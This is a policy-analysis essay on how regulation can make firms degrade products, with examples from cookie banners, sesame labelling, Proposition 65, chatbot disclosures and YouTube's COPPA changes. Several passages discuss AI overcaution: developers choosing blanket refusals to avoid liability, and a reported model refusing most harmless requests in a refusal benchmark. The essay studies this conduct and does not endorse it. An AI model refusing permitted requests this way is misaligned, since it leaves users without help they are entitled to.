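A safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability if it takes specified steps, can make removal even more attractive. The R Street Institute, a think tank, makes this complaint about US copyright law, which protects online services that remove material after an accusation, before any court has found it unlawful. A service that keeps a lawful video online risks an expensive lawsuit, but removing it usually annoys only one user. Similar reasoning leads doctors to order unnecessary tests and banks to report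 harmless transactions.

Chatbots fit this theory in some respects. A developer may earn a few cents from an answer that is worth thousands of dollars to the user, yet bear most of the liability if the answer is harmful. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* argues that the pressure on AI developers may be stronger than on newspapers, because a publisher can review every sentence before printing it and a developer can't. But a developer has far more control over what its model writes than a billboard company has over its customers' slogans. Liability gives the developer a reason to use that control by training the model differently or building a better classifier.

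Wu's *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011) argues that the law should grant intermediaries immunity only where the conditions that produce harmful over-removal exist. A drafter can apply the same approach to AI. Over-blocking is most likely when the liable firm gets little of the value of an answer and can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at reasonable cost. When it can, liability is more likely to produce a safer product.

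### When one firm builds and another adapts

So far the firm that pays for safety has also been the one that must comply. In AI these are often different firms, and Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show mathematically how a rule can then reduce safety. In their model a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and raises its safety from zero to β₀. A specialist, such as a company making a medical app, then adapts the system and may raise its safety further, to β₁. In the simplest version safety is the product's only quality, and customers pay for it. The two firms' profits are

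*U*(developer) = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

*U*(specialist) = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Costs are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

In this example, *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds safety until the next bit would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. The developer stops at 0.25, the specialist adds another 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.50. The developer's profit is 0.25 − 0.0625, or 0.1875.

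Suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist has to provide all 0.49 itself. That costs 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so the specialist still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer also collects 0.245 without doing any work, which is more than the 0.1875 it makes by investing. It therefore stops investing, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

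With an equal split, the developer prefers to do nothing whenever the floor is above 0.375, because half of 0.375 is the 0.1875 it earned before. A floor just above that level cuts final safety even more, by almost a quarter. Lower floors change nothing, and a floor of 0.50 or more can't reduce safety because the specialist must at least match the unregulated level. When Laufer and colleagues let the two firms renegotiate the split, the developer's share in the 0.49 case rises to about 88% and the specialist's profit disappears.

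Regulating both firms can avoid the problem. With a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, final safety doubles to 1.0 and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both firms would have wanted these levels without a law, but neither could trust the other to keep to them.

Laufer and colleagues found the same effect in a larger example with one developer and three specialists, which included performance as well as safety. A safety floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three fields and lowered total safety across all three. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the developer prevented this backfiring and raised safety in the least safe field.

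In this model, firms invest too little in safety, which is a different failure from making a product less useful. The model comes closest to degradation when safety work makes performance more expensive to improve, because a safety floor can then lead firms to spend less on performance. But the regulator observes safety itself and enforces the floor perfectly, so no firm can satisfy it with a label or a blanket refusal. The result is also purely theoretical. Some companion chatbot laws resemble the risky case because they put duties on the operator of an app rather than on the developer of the underlying model, but a developer with many other customers may keep investing for their sake.

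*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the opposite mistake, over-regulation. Developers in its race can skip precautions and move *s* times faster. If the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*, skipping precautions is better for the group, and a regulator who punishes all risk-taking alike makes the group worse off. When *s* is 1.5, the threshold is a one-in-three chance of disaster. The threshold is this high because, in this model, a reckless developer that causes a disaster loses its own winnings but harms no bystanders. The model may suit commercial failures, but it is a poor guide to rules about weapons or suicide.

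### When competition limits degradation

Users who dislike refusals can go elsewhere. The James Madison Institute's *AI free speech and fitting LLMs into existing law* relies on this when it argues that users and competitors can reward or punish what a developer chooses to refuse, but it gives no data on customers switching. Kireyev's chat logs don't provide that data either, because they don't record where users went after a refusal.

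In the worked example, competition affects the lost-sales column. If customers can easily switch and the broad block loses 25 in sales instead of 9, its total cost rises to 27 and the firm builds the precise classifier even without a charge.

This pressure is much weaker when the rule binds every rival. If customers expect the same refusals everywhere, the broad block might lose only 3, for a total of 5. A firm could still gain customers by being the first to comply precisely, unless the rule requires a blunt measure. If a statute requires firms to switch off a feature for all minors, for example, no firm can win those users back with a better version.

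Competition also does little for users who bring in little revenue. Kimi K2.6, for example, refused most of the harmless requests in RefusalBench. Protein designers can switch to a rival, but they are probably too small a share of Kimi's customers for losing them to matter much.

Customers can punish a developer for degrading a model only if they notice the degradation. An open refusal is obvious, but a customer who gets a vague summary may not realise that the model could have given a full answer. A rule that counts refusals could therefore push developers towards vague answers, which customers are less able to punish.

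Even where competition works, it protects usefulness and not necessarily safety, since people with dangerous requests can switch too.

### If AI makes compliance cheaper

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI will itself reduce the cost of obeying AI regulation. They expect future systems to test other models for weaknesses, run safety evaluations, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. Some costs would remain, because AI can't replace testing that inherently needs human participants or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a release.

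Whether AI reduces degradation depends on which response it makes cheaper. If AI halves the cost of all the work in the worked example, the precise classifier costs 11 in total and the broad block costs 10, so the firm still chooses the broad block. The classifier becomes the cheaper option only if the cost of work falls by more than about 56%. AI could also make paper compliance almost free, because writing a plausible safety report is easier to automate than making a product safer.

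O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish the cost of complying from the *opportunity cost*, which includes what consumers lose when a product never reaches them. They cite a study finding that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave. Cheaper paperwork might have kept some of those apps available, but not those whose business depended on something the law prohibited.

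Their main proposal is an *automatability trigger*, a clause that delays a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work. In their sample text, a rule on exporting dangerous models would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can identify which models the rule covers. The system's false positive and false negative rates could not exceed 1%, each evaluation could cost no more than $10,000, and every regulated firm would have to be able to buy the system on fair terms.

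The price cap and the fair terms would help the start-up in the worked example, which could never justify building its own tool. But this trigger ensures only that firms have a cheap way to find out whether the rule applies. A drafter worried about degradation would need to tie the trigger to the safeguard instead, so that the duty begins once firms can buy a classifier that catches enough harmful requests without blocking too many harmless ones. The main risk of any such trigger, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that the dangerous capability may arrive before the tool does. If the danger is severe and imminent, a legislature may reasonably accept a broad block until the tool is available.

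## Duties to warn, label or ask consent

Legislators often choose to require a notice because it seems the mildest kind of rule. A firm may keep selling the same product if it tells people something about it. The cheapest way to comply is usually to print the notice and change nothing else, but firms have sometimes changed the product too. When the United States began requiring labels for sesame, some bakers added sesame to bread that had never contained it. A California law on toxic chemicals also requires only a warning, but it has led manufacturers to remove the chemicals.

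### Cookie banners

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device. Some keep a user logged in or remember a shopping basket, and others let advertising companies track a person across sites. Under Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, a site needs the visitor's consent to store or read anything on the device that isn't strictly necessary for the service they requested. The GDPR raised the standard for consent in May 2018. The visitor has to take a clear, affirmative step, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count, and regulators expect refusing to be as easy as accepting.

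Neither law requires a banner. A site can comply by dropping its tracking cookies, or by asking for consent fairly and accepting the answers. The share of visitors who consent depends heavily on how the site asks. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. Among visitors who made a choice, 0.16% accepted everything when the notice listed categories of cookie with every optional box unticked, and 83.55% did when every box was already ticked. In about three million records from 2,000 other websites, supplied by the consent company Cookiebot, the figures were 5.59% and 98.84%. A site that depended on targeted advertising therefore had a very strong reason to steer visitors towards accepting.

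Utz and colleagues examined 1,000 consent notices from popular European sites in August 2018, three months after the GDPR took effect. About 86% gave visitors no choice beyond an "OK" button, even in the settings, and 57% steered people towards agreeing with design tricks such as a highlighted "accept" button. The share of popular sites showing a notice had risen from 46% in January of that year to 62%, but the number of outside services on those sites, such as advertising trackers, had barely changed.

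Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, measured how many banners met even the basic legal requirements. In September 2019 they ran a program over the 10,000 most-visited websites in the UK and collected the design of 680 banners built with the five most common consent tools. A banner passed if it met three conditions:

- The visitor had to do something explicit to consent, such as clicking a button.
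- Rejecting everything took no more clicks than accepting everything.
- No optional box was ticked in advance.

Only 11.8% of the sites passed. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the page as consent. The typical site that listed its data partners named 315. Where sites described these partners, the descriptions averaged nearly 8,000 words, or about half an hour's reading.

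The same team then tested eight banner designs on 40 people in the US, using a browser extension that inserted pop-ups into their ordinary browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the chance of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing individual purposes or companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice blocked the page or sat at its edge did not affect people's answers. Forty young, mostly university-educated Americans are a poor sample of European web users, but the much larger German experiment also found that design had a large effect.

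Most of these banners broke the law, so the cookie story is partly about weak enforcement, and the problem lasted. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, describes a check of 300 consent notices on news sites, of which 297 used manipulative designs. Strict enforcement would have made refusing easier and probably reduced tracking a good deal. But it would not have removed the banners, because a law-abiding site that wants to track people still has to ask each of them. In the German study, 61 respondents to a follow-up survey had clicked on the notice; 44 said they did so because it annoyed them, and 11 to protect their privacy.

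Defenders of the law reply that a site which doesn't track people needs no banner, so the banners are the sites' own choice. This is a good answer to a publisher that shares data with 315 companies, but it is less convincing for a small site. The German shop used Google Analytics to count its visitors, embedded YouTube videos and had Facebook buttons, all of which stored cookies. An owner who only wants to show a video and count visits may need consent despite having no interest in tracking anyone. Even the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release about simplifying these rules, appears on a page with a banner asking permission to compile anonymous statistics. The exemption for "strictly necessary" cookies is too narrow, so visitors see much the same pop-up whether a site wants to count them or sell their browsing history, and they learn to click it away either way.

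EU governments now accept part of this complaint. On October 21, 2026 the Council, which represents them, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council would drop the need for consent for six purposes. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), these include a site's own anonymous visitor count and measuring advertisements matched only to the page on screen. An analytics service that also uses the data for its own purposes would still need consent. Sites would have to let people refuse with one click, and could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months. The Council deleted the Commission's plan for browser signals, which would have let people give one answer for all sites.

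None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), which Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) expects in February 2027. Member states would then have 24 months after the final text takes effect to write the cookie rules into national law, so Europeans will probably see today's banners until at least 2029. After that, a site could still ask someone who always refuses for consent three times a year.

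### Sesame in the bread

A 2004 US law required food companies to label eight major allergens, including milk, peanuts and wheat. In 2021 Congress added sesame, which about 0.23% of consumers are allergic to, and the change took effect in 2023. Some companies responded by adding sesame to their products, although legislators had expected them to declare it where it was present and perhaps remove it from a few products.

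Their reasoning makes sense for a bakery that makes seeded and plain buns on the same equipment. Sesame spreads easily, and a representative of one food sanitation company compared eliminating it to removing all the sand from a beach. If a trace ends up in a plain bun that doesn't list sesame, the bakery faces a recall and perhaps a lawsuit. Printing "may contain sesame" gives little legal protection, because that label is voluntary and the FDA says it is no substitute for good manufacturing practice. But if the bakery adds a little sesame flour to the recipe and lists it, a stray seed is no longer an undeclared allergen, so the bakery complies fully with the law and no longer has to worry about cleaning away every trace.

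Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres, in *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling*, measured how common this was. They used a government database that keeps old versions of ingredient lists and covers products making up about 85% of US food and drink sales. Between 2017 and October 2024, they found 240 products that added sesame and 182 that removed it. The federal law took effect in 2023, and 59% of the additions and 50% of the removals happened that year. Over 95% of the products that contained sesame at any point contained it throughout.

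The balance of additions and removals differed greatly between types of food. Bread and buns made up 69% of the additions but only 30% of the removals, or about 166 breads that gained sesame and 55 that lost it. Among all other foods, removals outnumbered additions by about 127 to 74. The law therefore seems to have reduced the use of sesame where firms could easily do without it and increased it where cleaning was hardest. Sesame flour accounted for 20% of the additions and 1% of the removals. Shoppers are unlikely to see or taste it in bread, so few bakers would add it to please them.

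These figures leave the size of the harm somewhat uncertain. An "addition" means that sesame newly appeared on an ingredient list, so a few of the 240 products may have contained it all along, for example in a spice mix. On the other hand, the 95% figure offers allergic shoppers limited reassurance because it covers only products that contained sesame. They need to know what share of the sesame-free bread disappeared, which can't be calculated from the study because it left out products that never contained sesame. The study also counts products rather than sales, and many of the products that changed were major brands or supermarkets' own.

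In 2023 the head of the FDA, Robert Califf, said the agency did not support the practice, which "limits options for consumers who are allergic to sesame", but acknowledged that it complied with the law. He also said that other manufacturers were setting aside factories or equipment as sesame-free, which improves safety but would mostly not show up in a count of ingredient lists.

The FDA had reason to expect that some firms would respond to the sesame law by adding sesame. After the 2004 act it surveyed 59 food companies, and the resulting report predicted that firms would use allergen labels more often for ingredients they had added intentionally. In 2016 the press reported that Kellogg's planned to add small amounts of peanut flour to several kinds of cracker. A drafter who checked the agency's files could have anticipated this response and given some legal protection to bakeries that met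 a defined cleaning standard and warned honestly of traces. Without that protection, a firm that tried to keep sesame out took a legal risk that a firm adding sesame avoided.

### California's Proposition 65

Under Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, the state keeps a list of about 900 chemicals that can cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. A company must warn people if its product could expose them to harmful amounts of a listed chemical. Californians see these warnings so often that they joke about them, according to The Washington Post's *California’s chemical warning labels are everywhere. A study finds they’re working*. Critics call this practice *over-warning*, which means warning so often, or about such small risks, that the warnings no longer inform anyone.

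This criticism of the labels' effect on shoppers is plausible, but the labels also influence companies. Jennifer Ohayon, a researcher at the Silent Spring Institute, which studies chemicals and health, interviewed 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. The institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports that 78% said the law had prompted businesses to change product ingredients. Of the manufacturers, 81% used the state's list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63% said the law had also changed what they sold outside California.

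Interviews like these probably make the companies look better than they are, since an executive would rather describe removing a toxin than defend using one. The institute's researchers also used a national health survey that tests blood and urine to track people's exposure to 37 chemicals, 26 of them on California's list. Levels of most of them fell after listing, both in California and nationwide. But the Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* (2024) acknowledges that levels of several unlisted chemicals fell too, so federal rules or consumer campaigns may explain much of the decline. California's strict limits on diesel exhaust probably explain part of the state's lower levels.

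The history of two closely related plastic softeners is more persuasive than the averages. After California listed the first, DEHP, in 2003, people's exposure to it fell while their exposure to the second, DiNP, rose. The state listed DiNP in 2013, and exposure to it then fell too. A general trend towards safer products would not easily explain why exposure to DiNP rose and then fell at that point. The same history shows firms satisfying the proxy, since they apparently replaced a listed chemical with an unlisted one that had similar effects. Manufacturers did much the same with BPA, a chemical used in can linings and till receipts. After California listed it in 2013, levels of BPA fell and levels of its unlisted relative BPS rose. Such substitutions satisfy the rule on paper, but their benefit to health is uncertain, and the switch from DEHP to DiNP led to a gain only because California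 later listed DiNP as well.

Proposition 65 lawsuits partly funded this second study, through payments that plaintiffs directed to the institute in place of civil penalties. The institute therefore has an interest in the law's reputation, though it did publish the unfavorable findings about substitutes.

Companies had several reasons to change their products rather than carry the warning. The most important, according to Ohayon, was that they are extremely reluctant to tell customers that a product contains something that causes cancer. The second was the threat of lawsuits, which private parties can bring as well as the state. OEHHA's *Proposition 65* (2025), a guide from the Californian agency that keeps the list, credits a settlement involving Heinz with reducing the level in crisps and chips of acrylamide, a chemical that forms when starchy food is fried. Companies can also avoid the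 warning by getting the chemical below a "safe harbour" level, and many replaced the ingredient altogether, as Scientific American also reported.

Some invented numbers illustrate the contrast with sesame. Suppose a bakery sells $20 million of plain buns a year and would have to spend $500,000 a year to keep them free of sesame. If it adds sesame and loses every allergic customer, and they account for 0.23% of sales, it loses $46,000 a year, so it will add the sesame. If the label instead read like a cancer warning and put off one customer in twenty, the bakery would lose $1 million and would clean its equipment. Only allergic people object to a sesame label, and they are too few to change the bakery's decision.

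The same reasoning explains why Proposition 65 produces so many unhelpful warnings alongside its successes. A car park operator can't change what is in exhaust fumes, and few drivers choose where to park by reading the warning at the entrance. The operator puts up a sign anyway because it costs almost nothing and protects against a lawsuit. A firm that isn't sure whether its product exceeds the limit may also add a warning if a label costs less than testing. The law works much better for packaged goods sold next to competing products.

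### Reminders that a chatbot is a machine

Since November 5, 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the conversation continues. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the disclosure to adults only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. For users they know to be minors, operators must by default give a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. The law also requires a protocol for users in crisis. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has a similar exception to its disclosure duty where it is obvious that the system is an AI, according to *AI Act update*, a briefing by Luxembourg's industry federation,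 FEDIL.

A line of text is enough to meet any of these duties. The three-hour rule is especially easy to meet because relatively few conversations last that long. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot in twenty-minute sessions throughout the day may never see the reminder. Adding the reminder also changes nothing else about the chatbot, including how it responds when a user says they are lonely or asks it to pretend to be a dead relative.

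Whether a reminder helps depends on whether the user was mistaken, and in telephone sales many people are. In 2019 Luo, Tong and colleagues published an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers. When the chatbot disclosed what it was before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers cared about the information, which is a good argument for requiring it. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss of sales, so a statute that omitted the timing would invite companies to delay the disclosure, much as some cookie banners put the "reject all" button on a second page. Article 50 addresses this by requiring the information at the latest when the person first interacts with the system.

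People who download a companion app are in a different position, because nearly all of them know that they are talking to software. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who study health communication, argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that telling them again is unlikely to weaken their attachment. They worry that it could make things worse for an isolated person, by reminding them at a bad moment that their only confidant isn't real. They base this on earlier research on loneliness and emotional disclosure, not a trial of the reminders, so the size of the risk is unknown. A ten-year-old, or someone losing touch with reality during a long conversation, may well need to be told. SB 243's focus on minors is easier to defend than New York's rule for everyone, though New York's rule also covers confused adults whom an operator has failed to notice.

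Most of these reminders hardly count as compliance by degradation, since a line of text every few hours barely makes the product worse. They may do more harm by leading legislators to believe they have dealt with the dangers of companion chatbots.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Article 50 contains four obligations, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* points out, and two of them concern content. Providers of generative AI must mark what their systems produce in a form that software can detect. Those who use the systems to make deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) must label them visibly. The duties began on August 2, 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking output, according to the consent-software vendor Usercentrics. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as FEDIL notes.

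Since September 1, 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell users when they find it.

Visible labels inform people but often don't affect what they believe. In a 2025 experiment, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how far they were persuaded. Labels are therefore a weak way for a legislature to protect voters from machine-written propaganda.

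Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. Altay and Gilardi tested this in 2024 on nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. When a headline was labelled as AI-generated, participants rated it as less accurate and were less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". If a newspaper used AI to tidy up an accurate story and labelled it as AI-generated, readers would therefore trust the story slightly less.

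The drawbacks of labelling give publishers a reason to look for exemptions. The EU's duty to label AI-written text does not apply where a person has reviewed the text before publication and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A careful editor who checks the facts does more for readers than a label would. But a website that publishes hundreds of machine-written articles a day could have an employee glance at each one and click "approve", which would be compliance only on paper. The exemption will improve what people read only if regulators ask for evidence that the review was real.

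Machine-readable marks avoid most of these problems because ordinary users never see them. A platform can use them to find synthetic images in bulk, and a journalist can use them to check a suspicious photograph. But people who intend to deceive have the most reason to remove them, and a screenshot may be enough to remove a mark stored in the file's data. Fraudsters will also leave off visible labels, and people used to seeing labels on honest AI content may trust an unlabelled fake more. Similarly, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in 2020 that putting fact-checking warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings.

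### Medical disclaimers that no law required

Chatbots used to tell people fairly often that they were not doctors. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, then searched the answers for disclaimers. The share of answers to questions that included one fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

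No general rule required these disclaimers, and developers dropped them. The study doesn't establish why, but the motive was probably commercial. Users dislike being told to see a doctor when they ask a simple question, and a rival's more confident answer looks better.

It is harder to say whether patients lost anything. The models also became more accurate over those years, and a disclaimer on every answer about a mild headache would be over-warning. A count of disclaimers doesn't measure whether the model now does something more useful, such as telling a person with chest pain to call an ambulance. It also leaves out notices outside the answer, like the line beneath ChatGPT's input box saying it can make mistakes. But if developers had been trying to cut only useless disclaimers, they would presumably have kept them for the readings most likely to be wrong, especially with medical images,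 where a confident mistake can do serious harm. With only about 1% left, there is little sign that they did.

A legislature could easily bring the disclaimers back, and developers would probably comply by attaching the same sentence to every answer about health. They would lose few customers, because their rivals would have to do the same. Users would soon skip the sentence, even when it mattered. The voluntary disclaimers disappeared because they put developers at a slight disadvantage and brought them no benefit. A compulsory disclaimer would stay on the screen, but it would give no one a reason to improve the answers.

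### When a notice changes the product

A notice gives a firm a reason to improve its product if displaying the notice costs the firm more than fixing the problem, and if fixing the problem ends the duty to display the notice.

| Notice | What would end the duty | What displaying it costs the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner | Giving up tracking, and the income from it | Little, if the design steers people to accept |
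| Sesame label | Keeping every trace of sesame out | Sales to a very small group |
| Proposition 65 warning on packaged goods | Getting the chemical below a set level | Sales to many customers |
| Reminder that a companion is a machine | Nothing the operator can do to the chatbot | Almost nothing |
| Visible label on AI content | Not using AI, or in some cases human review | Some trust, even when the content is accurate |

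Only the Proposition 65 warning meets both conditions, and only for some products. The companion reminder meets neither. Making it more prominent would not help much, because a companion chatbot remains a machine however well its operator designs it. If the reminder annoyed users enough to drive them away, the operator would look for a way to hide it or would leave the state.

A drafter who wants better chatbots should therefore tie the notice to something the developer can change. For example, a state could require the developer of a companion app to disclose on its download page if the app has not passed an independent test of how it treats distressed users. Parents could use the notice to choose between apps, and the developer could remove it by passing the test. A medical chatbot could carry a similar notice only on answers to the kinds of questions for which its error rate exceeds a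 set limit.

Such a rule could still fail in the ways older laws have. The test would become the new proxy, and a developer might train its model to pass it while leaving similar conversations as bad as before, much as manufacturers moved from DEHP to DiNP. A small operator that could not afford the test would display the notice indefinitely, as car parks do. The regulator would also have to specify the notice's wording, size and position, or firms would design it to be ineffective, as websites did with cookie banners.

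## Bans and liability

Bans and liability give a firm a stronger reason than most notices do to change its product, but also a stronger reason to withdraw it. If a chatbot contributes to a user's suicide, the family can sue the developer, but nobody can sue on behalf of the people a chatbot would have helped if its developer had not shut it down.

Suppose a mental health app earns its maker $5 million a year and is worth $20 million a year to its users. It contributes to ten serious harms a year, and the maker pays $1 million in damages for each. Spending $3 million a year on safety would reduce the harms to four. The maker would lose $5 million a year if it did nothing and $2 million if it did the safety work, so it closes the app. Closing it is a bad outcome because the safer app would have given users $20 million of value for $7 million in safety work and remaining harm. If the app were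 worth only $6 million a year to its users, closing it would be right.

A ban also closes the app. If researchers then find a way to cut the harms to one a year for the same $3 million, the maker can relaunch the app under the liability rule and earn $1 million. Under the ban, the improved app is still illegal, so the maker has no reason to pay for the research unless it can sell the app somewhere else.

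The example assumes that the firm knows what each harm will cost. In practice, a court decides afterwards whether the firm was careless and how much it owes. A firm that can't predict the verdict has a reason to take precautions that will look good in court, whether or not they help anyone.

### Patients who cannot sue

Doctors have worked with this uncertainty for decades. *Defensive medicine* means ordering tests or treatment mainly to guard against a lawsuit. It is hard to measure because almost every patient can sue, so researchers lack a comparison group. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found one in the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. Active-duty service members can't sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their dependants can, as can anyone treated at a civilian hospital under contract to the system.

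Frakes and Gruber used records from 2003 to 2013 covering nearly 12 million people, and focused on hospital inpatients. Because military and civilian hospitals may practise medicine differently for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, Frakes and Gruber measured the gap between them for service members and subtracted the same gap for dependants and retirees, who can sue in either place. For example, if care in military hospitals cost 10% less for service members and 5% less for dependants and retirees, the remaining 5% would be the effect of immunity. They also studied closures of military hospitals, which moved many service members to places where they could sue.

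Both methods showed that patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less care, measured by spending. Most of the difference was in diagnosis, where these patients had 22% less testing, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital.

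This is the best available evidence that liability can produce effort with little benefit, though Frakes and Gruber call it only "suggestive". Service members are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so the doctors may gain less from ordering an extra test. Figures on deaths and readmissions could also miss some harms, such as a late diagnosis that leaves someone in pain for a year. The effect is also moderate, since about 95% of the spending remained when doctors had no fear of litigation, which Frakes and Gruber call a key determinant of how American doctors treat patients.

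Doctors responded to liability by doing more, such as ordering unnecessary scans, but AI developers can more easily have their chatbots refuse to answer. A hospital can usually bill somebody for an extra scan, and its doctors can't easily turn away a patient who has already been admitted. The closest AI equivalent of an unnecessary scan is ending every answer about health with advice to see a doctor. A drafter who expects liability to make AI firms more careful should therefore ask whether refusing to answer would protect those firms just as well.

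### Children's videos on YouTube

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) bars American online services aimed at children under 13 from collecting personal information without a parent's verifiable consent. Since 2013, personal information has included cookies and other identifiers that can be used to recognise a device over time. A paid service can treat a credit card payment as consent, but a free one has no cheap way to get it, so in practice COPPA bans personalised advertising on free content for children.

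In September 2019 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $170 million to settle charges from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that YouTube had broken this law. From January 1, 2020 YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements on videos "made for kids". It also removed comments, playlists, notifications of new videos and personalised recommendations from these videos. The changes applied worldwide, to adult viewers as well as children. A creator who failed to label a children's video risked a penalty of up to $42,530.

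*COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,066 leading American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. Before the settlement, 697 had made only children's videos, 3,772 had made none and the rest had made both. The channels with no children's videos served as the comparison group because the new restrictions didn't apply to them. In the published version, children's channels released 18% less content than they otherwise would have and lost 20% of their views. The proportion of original material fell by 9% as creators reused more old footage, and handwritten captions became 28% less common. Viewers' ratings fell by 9%.

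In the working paper, 17.5% of the children's channels published nothing in 2020, against 5.1% of the comparison group. Of the channels that had made both kinds of video, 36% stopped making children's videos. Creators probably stopped mainly because of money. YouTube doesn't publish its advertising prices, but one children's creator gave the researchers figures showing a 73% drop.

The quarter of children's channels with the fewest subscribers lost about 36% of their views, while the largest quarter lost almost none, so total viewing fell by less than the 20% average. Without personal data, YouTube probably found it harder to match children with obscure channels and recommended famous ones instead.

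The estimates have some weaknesses. The pandemic began two months after the change and affected both how much children watched and how easily creators could film. Advertisers may also have moved money from children's channels to the comparison group, which would exaggerate the gap. But Johnson and colleagues chose their sample from a list of the top channels in 2021, which leaves out any that had shrunk too much to qualify, so the true losses may have been larger.

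Even so, most of this was not compliance by degradation. COPPA is meant to stop companies tracking children without their parents' consent, and YouTube stopped collecting the data. Parents who care a lot about tracking may accept 18% fewer videos in exchange for less of it. Johnson and colleagues did not try to put a value on the privacy, and they point out that children might be better off watching less YouTube, depending on what they do instead. But educational channels cut their output by a similar amount, and losing accurate captions is bad for deaf children and for those learning to read.

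The loss of playlists and recommendations is a better candidate. COPPA let a service use an identifier for its own "internal operations", which included personalising content, so Johnson and colleagues think YouTube may have gone further than the law required. The FTC may share the responsibility. In *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Collins said that some of YouTube's obligations under the settlement went beyond the law. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, blamed Google, saying the company had chosen to make independent creators bear the consequences of its violation. All three explanations can be partly true. A company that has just paid a record penalty has little reason to test how much personalisation an exemption allows, especially when creators bear much of the cost of caution.

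### Craigslist's personal advertisements

Craigslist, a classified advertising website, faced a much vaguer risk than YouTube, which knew which videos its settlement covered. In 2018, Congress passed FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking. It removed websites' immunity from lawsuits if they knowingly assisted, supported or facilitated trafficking. It also made it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote prostitution, punishable by up to 25 years in prison if the operator recklessly disregarded the fact that this contributed to trafficking.

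Congress passed the bill on March 21. Two days later, before it had become law, Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, where people looked for dates as well as sex. Gizmodo noted that the closure included the platonic listings. Craigslist said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2018) that "any tool or service can be misused", that it could not take the risk, and that it hoped to bring the section back one day.

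The timing and the company's own words are unusually strong evidence that Craigslist closed the section because of the liability risk. It is less clear how much legitimate use was lost. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) reports that advertisements for commercial sex dominated the section, so the danger was real. Craigslist could not cheaply tell a trafficker's advertisement from a consenting adult's, or be sure that a prosecutor would accept its efforts to do so, whereas closing the section removed the risk completely.

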